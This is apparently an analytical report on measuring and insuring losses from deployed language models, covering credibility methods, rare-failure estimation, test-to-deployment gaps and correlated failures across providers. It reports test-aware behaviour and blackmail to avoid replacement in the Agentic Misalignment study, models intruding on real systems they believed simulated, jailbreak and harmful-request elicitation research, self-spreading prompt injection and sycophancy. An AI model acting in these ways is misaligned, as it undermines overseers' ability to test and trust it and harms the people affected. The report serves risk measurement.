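The first failure doubles Laplace's estimate and triples the Jeffreys estimate. This greatly raises the expected number of failures but barely lowers the chance that the next use succeeds. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) contrasts this gradual revision with the claim that something never fails, which a single failure disproves.

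The choice of prior can matter even when some failures have occurred. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares rules for deciding when a model is confident enough for a company to accept its decision. At the sample sizes it studies, one way of setting the threshold kept errors within the promised limit under the uniform prior (Laplace's) but not under the Jeffreys prior. Rules that used the observed accuracy directly did much worse. With 250 test items and a promised accuracy of 99%, the actual accuracy under these rules fell short in 50% to 65% of trials. The rules based on a bound did not support any promise in this case, which was reasonable because even 250 correct answers in a row leave a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate, above the 1% that a 99% promise allows.

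Neither standard prior contains information about language models. A company that knows how often similar systems fail should use that knowledge instead, and insurers have a long-established method for this.

### Loss events per company-year

An insurer usually counts loss events per company-year. If these follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown yearly rate λ, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and has a mean of a / b. The probability of k events in T company-years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−Tλ). Multiplying the two gives

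λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a mean of (a + k) / (b + T). The analyst adds the number of observed events, k, to a and the number of observed years, T, to b, so the prior carries as much weight as b years of experience.

Suppose an insurer expects 0.5 loss events a year and gives this prior the weight of one year, so a is 0.5 and b is 1. It then observes two events in ten company-years. The new estimate is 2.5 / 11, or 0.227 events a year. The 90% range runs from about 0.05 to 0.50, so a company could average anywhere from one loss every 19 years to one every two years.

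Actuaries can get the same figure from a weighted average. Credibility, usually written Z, is the weight they give to a group's own loss record, and the rest of the weight goes to the wider average. Here

Z = T / (T + b) = 10 / 11

and the estimate is 10/11 × 0.2 + 1/11 × 0.5 = 0.227.

In this model, b equals the average loss frequency divided by the variance of that frequency between companies. The more companies differ, the smaller b is and the more a company's own record counts relative to the average. With a ten-year prior instead of a one-year prior, the same two events would give an estimate of 0.35, and ten years without a loss would give 0.25 instead of 0.045.

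For language models, both the average and b are partly guesses. An insurer could start from Chubb's record of about ten cyber claims per 100 policies among its largest US policyholders, but it would have little evidence of how far the rate of AI losses differs from that. Hardly any company has used agents for ten years, so the ten company-years would probably have to come from several companies, and the resulting estimate would describe the group better than any one member.

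### The 1,082-claim standard

An older method, classical credibility, sets a number of claims at which an insurer can rely entirely on a group's own record. The usual standard requires a 90% probability that the observed number of claims is within 5% of the expected number. A Poisson count with mean n has a standard deviation of √n, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so

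n = (1.645 / 0.05)² = 1,082

With fewer claims, Z is the square root of the number of claims divided by 1,082.

The hypothetical retailer, with 200 loss events a year, would reach a Z of 43% after one year and full credibility after about five and a half. A group of companies with 0.227 events a year each would need almost 4,800 company-years to reach full credibility. For maintenance agents that each destroy data once in 50 years, the figure is about 54,000. Even the 173 generative AI lawsuits that Trout and colleagues counted would give a Z of only 40% if a single insurer had covered them all.

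These figures are for frequency alone. To estimate total losses equally well, the insurer needs 1,082 × (1 + CV²) claims, where CV is the standard deviation of a single loss divided by its mean. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the insurer needs 10,820 claims. For Pareto losses with a tail index of 2 or less, no number of claims is enough. The standard also assumes that claims are independent, so 1,082 refunds caused by one outdated returns policy would not meet it.

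With two events in ten company-years, the classical method gives a Z of 4% and an estimate of 0.49, more than twice the gamma-Poisson figure. The classical formula doesn't account for how much companies differ. The gamma-Poisson method is more useful for a new line of insurance, because the classical one puts nearly all the weight on an industry average that insurers don't yet have.

### Getting more from each test

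A company can't always run enough tests to see a rare failure. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so the same prompt may succeed 999 times and then fail. Recording only whether each test passed therefore discards information. To avoid this, some researchers estimate each prompt's probability of failure, even when no failure has occurred.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They take the ten highest values in a small test, fit a straight line to them on a transformed scale, and extend the line to estimate the highest value in a much larger set of queries. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as the worst flood in a century.

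Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this continues, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last query would fail about 1.7% of the time, although the company would probably have seen no failures in its test.

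Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error across those settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed scores.

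A budget depends on the average risk over all queries, so a forecast for the worst query isn't enough. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out responses that give the same information in other words.

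Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure harmful answers more directly. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and collect those answers. They then use importance sampling, weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered model. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original would, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

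The researchers tested importance sampling with 313 harmful requests on five small open models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling with 10,000, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Importance sampling also needed fewer samples than ordinary sampling to estimate how often two models hallucinated in reply to leading questions.

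Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore poorly predict how often the model will fail when thousands of customers make the same request in their own words.

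Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model makes different mistakes from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a case in which it gave an estimate about 77 times too low. They studied coding mistakes that extra training had made rare. Their method reverses the effect of that training, then continues in the same direction until the mistake is common enough to measure. It then calculates how fast the failure rate changes at that point and extrapolates back to the trained model.

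With about 1,000 checked answers per measurement, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, at rates as low as about one in 100,000. The worst underestimate was too low by a factor of about eight. All the tests used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

These methods mostly suit model developers. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals, and Reichherzer and colleagues' requires word-by-word probabilities from the model before and after training. A company that rents a model can apply Jones and colleagues' method through repeated sampling, but that is expensive. Importance sampling also deliberately produces many failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous with agents if the failures are severe. Its method instead trains agents so that a few tasks are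 enough to forecast their worst behavior.

### Scoring the estimates

To choose between estimation methods, researchers need a way to score their errors. One standard score, for a true probability q and an estimate p, is

q / p − ln(q / p) − 1

Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite score, even if the true probability is only slightly above zero.

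*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The paper uses the score to compare four methods on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and earlier researchers had measured them with about 4.3 billion samples for each type of input.

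When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the paper's own method came first on two of the three models and tied for first on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. An insurer that could go bankrupt by underestimating losses might reasonably prefer the older method, while a company deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price needs the less biased one. Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds for large models.

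### Repeated prompts and the definition of failure

A company can repeat prompts even without access to a model's internals. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* ran each of 90 safety-benchmark prompts 100 times per model at the least random setting. With only three answers per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B had nearly equal safety scores (0.978 and 0.989). The difference between them was much clearer with 100 answers per prompt, but its size depended on the definition of failure.

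| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful answers, failures to refuse and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Including failures to refuse more than triples Gemma's failure rate, and including gibberish more than quadruples GPT-OSS's. The definition of failure therefore affects these rates more than the sampling error in 9,000 answers does. A company should choose its definition before testing, based on which answers would cost it money.

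For Gemma, the broadest rate implies about 19,500 failures in 100,000 queries, but only if every query resembles the benchmark's prompts, which cover subjects such as fraud and weapons. If one in 1,000 of a company's queries resembled those prompts, 100,000 queries would include 100 of them and produce about 20 such failures.

### Failures of a new kind

After a company has found and fixed some failures, it also needs to know how likely a new kind is. The Good-Turing estimate, which biologists use for undiscovered species, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 10,000 tests produced 40 failures, including 12 kinds that appeared only once, the chance of the next test revealing a new kind would be about 12 in 10,000.

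*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. An ordinary 95% bound is valid when the number of tests is fixed in advance. If a company checks the bound after every test and stops when it likes the result, the bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The paper's bound remains valid however often the company checks it.

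They tried the rule on records of real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Even 10% is high for an agent that can delete a database. When a cheap automatic judge did most of the checking, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the company would have needed to run 8,943.

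### When 10,000 tests are worth a few hundred

All these estimates become unreliable if the test inputs differ from real ones in unknown ways, or if similar tests count as independent.

Test inputs are most realistic when they come from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a behavior they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its search tool as a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather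 than to changes in what users asked.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with chats from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents than for the rest. A test on ordinary chats that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence about an agent's failure rate. A company can also learn little from past conversations about attackers who adapt.

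If a company knows how its test inputs differ from real ones, it can correct for the difference. Li and colleagues weight each failure by how common that type of task is in real use relative to the test. For example, if refund questions make up 5% of a company's tests but 20% of its real conversations, each failure on a refund question should count four times. The method can't correct for a type of task that the company never tested.

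Dependence between tests is easier to overlook. Suppose a company writes 100 questions, has a language model reword each one 100 times, and sees no failures in the resulting 10,000 tests. Suppose also that its chatbot has trouble with a few questions, which it gets wrong in 30% of wordings, and always answers the rest correctly. A hundred wordings would almost certainly expose a troublesome question, so the company has learned that all 100 of its questions are fine. But those questions count as only 100 independent trials. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the questions customers ask could still be troublesome. The chatbot would get 30% of those wrong, for an overall failure rate of up to 0.9%.

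| Hypothetical set of 10,000 tests, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in 5 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions, one wording each | 0.03% | 1,500 |
| 2,000 questions, five wordings each | 0.054% | 2,700 |
| 100 questions, 100 wordings each | 0.9% | 45,000 |

The 100 reworded questions provide about as much information as 333 independent tests. The formula for correlated agents gives nearly the same number, 326, when the correlation between wordings of the same question is 0.3.

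Published tests can have this problem too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if repeated answers are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, its 9,000 answers per model would provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But the 7,725 rewordings came from only 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of almost every request on both sides. The result shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of the same requests, but not whether it can predict the risk of new requests.

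A company can't measure the correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. It has to use prompts that did cause failures, for instance by running the same test on a weaker model and checking whether the failures are concentrated in a few prompts.

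## Whether a measured rate still holds after the system changes

A failure rate describes the system that produced the data. A company that uses it in next year's budget assumes stationarity, meaning that the process that produced past losses will also produce future ones. Insurers rarely need this to hold exactly. For example, if repair costs rise by 4% a year, an actuary can adjust old losses to today's prices. According to Trout and colleagues, traditional actuarial models need a pattern of losses that stays stable or changes gradually.

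At least five things can change for a deployed language model:

| What changes | What it mainly affects | How the deployer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Failure rate | Notices from the model's provider, repeated tests |
| Tools and permissions | Severity, and the share of failures that cost money | Its own configuration records |
| Users and tasks | Exposure and failure rate | Usage logs |
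| Attackers | Number of attacks and their success rate | Detectors, new attack tests |
| Law | The share of the harm that the deployer pays for | Court decisions and new statutes |

A rate can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. Gray Swan's retrained attacker, for example, succeeded far more often against an unchanged Claude Opus 5.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat measurements of behavior as valid only for the model, prompt and configuration tested. A similar design is not enough evidence that another model will behave the same way. They also note that SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance for banks on managing model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly.

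### The argument from rapid change

The case against using loss history for AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems change substantially within months.
2. Loss data take years to collect and settle.
3. By the time the data are ready, they therefore describe systems that nobody uses any more.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In November 2026 METR reported that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)) over a one-year insurance policy.

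But a time horizon measures capability, and losses could fall, stay level or rise as it grows tenfold. A model with a longer horizon should fail less often on a fixed task. If a company instead always gave its agent tasks as long as the model's horizon, half would fail both this year and next, but next year's tasks would be ten times as long and might put more money at risk.

The second premise is true of lawsuits such as Wolf River Electric's, which had produced no ruling on liability after ten months, but not of the hypothetical retailer's chatbot losses. The chatbot causes about four $500 payouts a week, so the retailer could have a usable loss record for a new model within a few months.

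Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that the changes greatly affect every part of the chain from failure to loss. Some parts change slowly. The damages in the Air Canada case depended on the price of two tickets, which a better chatbot would not have changed. A contract that limits what a customer can recover usually stays in force until someone renegotiates it. Employees may also keep the same checking habits through several model updates, though they may check less as the model improves.

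Suppose the hypothetical retailer replaces its model. Staff check 4,000 of the new model's conversations and find 20 false statements, so the failure rate has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%. Last year's records still supply the other inputs, one payout for every 20 false statements and $500 per payout:

400,000 × 0.5% × 1/20 × $500 = $50,000 a year

The retailer had to remeasure only one input. Its sample of 20 errors leaves the estimate uncertain by about 37% either way, and customers may find the new model's errors harder to notice. Even so, the retailer has a much better starting point than it would with no history.

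The law can stay the same for years and then change with one appeal ruling, so it is less stable than its usual pace of change suggests. Trout and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than the argument implies. They expect actuarial models to perform poorly "on their own" and advise insurers not to rely solely on past losses.

### Cyber risk also changes

Insurers have covered cyber risk profitably for years, even though attackers and software change constantly. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have priced this risk fairly well overall, based on their loss ratios (the share of premiums they pay out in claims). In 2017, two worldwide malware attacks hit insurers: WannaCry cost them about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion. The loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was still only 32.4%, lower than in earlier years.

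Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Insurers quickly raised premiums, and both premiums and loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels. Trout attributes the rise to the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies moved to remote work and criminals exploited the resulting security gaps. He treats it as a failure to foresee the pandemic's effects rather than a failure to price cyber risk. That distinction doesn't help anyone relying on stationarity, because the conditions that produced losses had changed and past losses didn't indicate that they would.

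Cyber insurers recovered because they could raise prices and because their policies excluded or limited many catastrophic losses. Their results are also averages over many customers, which Trout acknowledges are weak evidence of whether an insurer priced any one customer correctly. The cyber record is therefore less reassuring for a deployer estimating its own losses than for an insurer.

### The nuclear comparison

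Trout and colleagues offer nuclear power as a more dramatic precedent. They describe insurers' pricing as "remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s", despite very little data. They cite Trout's 2025 paper, which relies on two older documents.

A 1981 report worked backward from nuclear insurance premiums and found that insurers were in effect expecting a serious accident, one that damages the reactor core, about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated one in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission memo for the conclusion that the insurers were closer to the truth.

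Taylor's 1992 memo, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, presents an analysis of mishaps at US reactors from 1969 to 1990. The analysis estimates how likely each mishap was to lead to core damage and finds that the risk fell after the 1970s. Taylor considers the trend correct but warns that the absolute frequency is very uncertain. The memo is weak support for a comparison with insurers' estimates, because that comparison needs the absolute frequency and the memo's text does not discuss insurers' estimates.

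Better evidence comes from Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, a 1981 paper that sets out the calculation. In 1973 insurers charged $1,625 for each $1 million of coverage between $20 million and $40 million. About 58% of premiums was available to pay claims, so the insurers would break even if the yearly chance of a loss that large was

$1,625 × 0.58 / $1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1,060 per reactor

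The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 led to $25 million in settled damage claims after roughly 500 reactor-years of operation. The government's Reactor Safety Study implied that an accident this costly would happen once in 33,000 reactor-years, a rate that was too low by a factor of 66. The insurers' estimate of the rate was too low by a factor of about two.

Wood cautions that insurers had set these rates by judgment and that premiums may include extra for taking on risk. The comparison also depends on one accident. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, a first accident after 500 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate from about one per 140 reactor-years to one per 20,000. Three Mile Island was strong evidence against the government's figure, but it could not show that the insurers' figure was accurate.

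The insurers' figure looks less accurate against the longer record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, which is one every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. Relative to that range, the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 was 5 to 12 times too high, and the government's figure of 1 in 20,000 was 4 to 10 times too low.

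Insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, since the risk later fell. If so, an accurate rate went out of date even in an industry where plants run for decades. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that the sizes of nuclear losses changed too. Moderate accidents became less common and extreme ones more frequent, leaving a very heavy tail with an index of about 0.55.

The nuclear case shows that insurers can make a useful rough estimate with almost no loss history, although they avoided pricing the worst accidents because in 1973 they offered no more than $95 million of coverage. The case is much weaker evidence about rapid change. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

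### Testing the current system

Trout and colleagues propose frequent testing to make up for missing or outdated loss data. A company or its insurer would run the current system on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails, and use red teaming to estimate severity. For groups of agents, testers would also introduce faults, such as false data from one agent, and see whether the other agents contain or spread the problem. Some AI standards already require quarterly technical tests. At the growth rate METR reports, time horizons would lengthen about 1.8-fold between quarterly tests and tenfold between annual ones.

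Repeated tests can also reveal changes that nobody announced. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest running the same task many times before and after a change and comparing the distributions of answers. One measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a chatbot's answers to a question about returns change like this:

| Hypothetical answers | Before the update | After the update |
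|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 96% |
| Declines to answer | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong | 1% | 3% |

The distance is only 2 percentage points, but the rate of wrong answers has tripled from 1% to 3%. If a wrong answer costs $25 on average and other answers cost nothing, the expected loss per answer rises from $0.25 to $0.75. The company should therefore weight the change in each type of answer by its cost.

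How well tests predict behavior in use depends on what the company is testing for. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, while Sheahan and Carroll's were much less accurate for agents' misbehavior. With errors this large, last month's observed rate may be a better guide than a new test if an update changes the true failure rate by less than a factor of two.

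A company can combine the old version's failure rate in real use with test results by giving the old and new versions the same test. Suppose the old version failed 2% of test tasks but only 1% of real ones, and the new version fails 1% of test tasks. A reasonable forecast for the new version in real use is 0.5%. This method corrects for a test that is too hard or too easy, provided that the test overstates or understates the real failure rate by the same factor for both versions.

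That condition fails if the new version is better at recognizing tests and behaves differently when it recognizes one. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. The gap is large, though the runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show why it acts.

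Suppose an agent recognizes 80% of tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those and 1% of the rest. The measured rate is 0.28%. If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its rate in use is 1%, more than three times the measured rate, and running more tests of the same kind won't reduce the error. The error matters most for misbehavior that a model can choose to avoid. A chatbot that doesn't know the returns policy will probably get it wrong whether or not it recognizes the test.

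A model can also mistake a real system for a test. Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems after writing that they believed the targets were simulated, so a company can't dismiss bad behavior just because the model thought it was in a test.

### Discounting old data

A company doesn't have to choose between keeping its old data and discarding it. It can give each observation a weight that shrinks with age:

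weight = ½^(age / half-life)

With a half-life of 12 months, losses and exposure from a year ago count half as much as those from this month. The company then uses the weighted totals in the usual formulas.

Suppose the hypothetical retailer has five years of monthly records containing 1,000 loss events, spread evenly. The last column of the table is for a different case, in which the loss rate has been doubling every year. It compares the weighted estimate with the true current rate.

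| Half-life | Months of current data the record is worth | Loss events it is worth | 90% margin from chance | Estimate as a share of the true rate, if that rate doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 60 | 1,000 | ±5% | 29% |
| 36 months | 36 | 599 | ±7% | 37% |
| 12 months | 17 | 288 | ±10% | 53% |
| 3.6 months | 5.7 | 95 | ±17% | 79% |

Discounting older data faster makes the estimate noisier but bases it more on recent data. This is worthwhile for the retailer, because even the shortest half-life leaves 95 loss events.

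The rate of rare losses is much harder to estimate. With a half-life of 3.6 months, even an endless record is worth no more than 5.7 months of current data. The hypothetical maintenance agent would have about 0.01 expected losses in that time. A thousand such agents at unconnected companies would have about 9.5, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 53% either way. For these losses, pooling records across companies helps far more than waiting for a longer record. Old tests lose value just as quickly, so 10,000 tests without a failure would count as about 1,000 after a year, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%.

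The 3.6-month figure comes from METR's measure of capability, and nothing shows that loss rates change at that speed. The retailer can choose a half-life by checking which one would have best predicted each past month's losses from the months before it. A company with no losses can't do this, so it should try several half-lives and see how much the estimate changes.

The age of data is also a poor guide to how much weight it deserves when the system changes on a known date. If a company replaces its model in June, data from May may deserve much less weight than data from July, even though only two months separate them. If an agent gains permission to delete live data, its earlier record with read-only access contains almost no information about deletions, however recent that record is.

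## Losses that strike many firms at once

A thousand AI agents at unconnected companies are easier to insure than one, because only a few of the companies have a loss in a typical year and everyone's premiums pay for it. This pooling works only when losses are largely independent, meaning that a loss at one company has little effect on the chance of a loss at another. The kind of dependence insurers fear most is accumulation, in which one cause produces losses at many insured companies.

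### A portfolio of 1,000 companies

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. In one version, the losses are independent. In the other, all the companies use the same model, and half of each company's risk comes from a 0.5% chance a year that the model fails and costs them all $1 million each.

| Hypothetical insurer, per year | Independent losses | Half the risk shared |
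|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | just under $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $70 million |
| One-in-100-year loss | $18 million | $12 million |
| One-in-200-year loss | $19 million | about $1 billion |

The expected loss barely changes, but an insurer that charged each company only that amount would need 100 years of premiums to pay for the worst year. If it checked only the one-in-100-year loss, it would conclude that the shared risk was safer. The insurer could also underestimate the risk from its own records, because it has a 95% chance of going ten years without a shared failure, and its claims over those years would average about $5 million a year, half the true expected loss.

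An insurer can't reduce this risk much by signing up more customers. The correlation between any two companies' losses is about 0.5 here, so the portfolio spreads the risk only about as well as two independent companies would, however many join. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

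Spreading the companies across models reduces the one-in-200-year loss if the models fail independently. With three models, each used by a third of the companies, that loss falls to about $340 million, although model failures occur about three times as often.

### What the companies share

According to Trout and colleagues, three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) hold over 80% of the enterprise market for access to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Market share doesn't measure potential losses, since a company can use a model heavily for work that is unlikely to lead to a claim. Each provider also offers several models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers.

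Companies with different models may still share a cloud host or a tool. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. Researchers also found a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customer data. An attack that works on all models, such as a prompt injection that copies itself from agent to agent, would be worse. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has caused a major loss.

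A court ruling can create liability for companies that share no technology. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

Agents can also affect one another. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues know of no catastrophic losses from such feedback loops, but they expect that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures among interacting agents.

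### Different models, same mistakes

Using a second provider protects a company from the first one's outages, but much less from wrong answers. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* that the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen have warned about this.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt people too. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points, and more accurate models shared more errors. Companies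 that all choose among the most accurate models are therefore choosing the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

The overlap also limits how much a company can gain by consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

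The most important factor in accumulation is how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on the correlation between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%, so an insurer that measured only pairs would underestimate how often all models fail together. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also appear as a failure by every model. In a smaller comparison of 15 models on mixed subjects, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers.

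*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a 60% chance to something that then happened would have identical errors.

### Would the losses fall in one year?

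These tests measure mistakes that models make all the time. If every company's chatbot gives the same wrong answers every year, each company has a higher expected loss, but the insurer has a disastrous year only if the losses or claims arrive together.

| | Outage | Sudden defect | Slow shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | A provider's servers fail for a day | An update makes a model approve refunds it should refuse | Hiring tools at many companies reject the same kind of applicant |
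| When companies notice | Within minutes | After days or weeks | Perhaps after years |
| Main cost | Lost business | Wrong payments and customers' claims | Lawsuits |
| Losses in one policy year? | Yes | Mostly, though lawsuits may come later | No, but the claims could be |

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, suddenly made the model more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it a week later after many users objected. Trout and colleagues argue that such quick fixes limit accumulation, because flaws have less time to do damage than, say, a toxic chemical whose victims sue decades later. This argument applies only to flaws that somebody notices.

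A hiring experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how losses from bias might build up slowly. They simulated up to 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. But if part of it were unlawful discrimination, the employers would be adding to their potential losses every year without knowing it.

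A court ruling could then bring years of claims at once. "Claims-made" liability policies cover claims that arrive during the policy year, even if the harm happened earlier, so a bias that did harm over several years could cause very large losses in a single policy year. Policies that cover harm done during the year would divide the cost among several policy years, but the insurer would still learn of the full cost at about the same time.

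### The CrowdStrike outage

The nearest precedent involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update with 21 data fields instead of the expected 20, and the computers crashed. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The average loss was $44 million, which implies that about a quarter of those companies lost money. Industry averages ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, and Delta Air Lines put its own loss at $500 million. The same fault can therefore cost companies very different amounts, unlike in the hypothetical portfolio.

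Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500 loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated the insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion, and the analytics firm CyberCube estimated it at $400 million to $1.5 billion. According to Guy Carpenter, the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance.

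Policy terms also kept payments low. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often eight hours or more, and many organizations had fixed their computers by then. Large companies had high deductibles and policy limits that were low compared with what an outage could cost. Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually didn't pay because it requires physical damage, as an executive of the insurer Intact explained in Canadian Underwriter's *Why CrowdStrike insured losses weren’t as big as expected* (2024).

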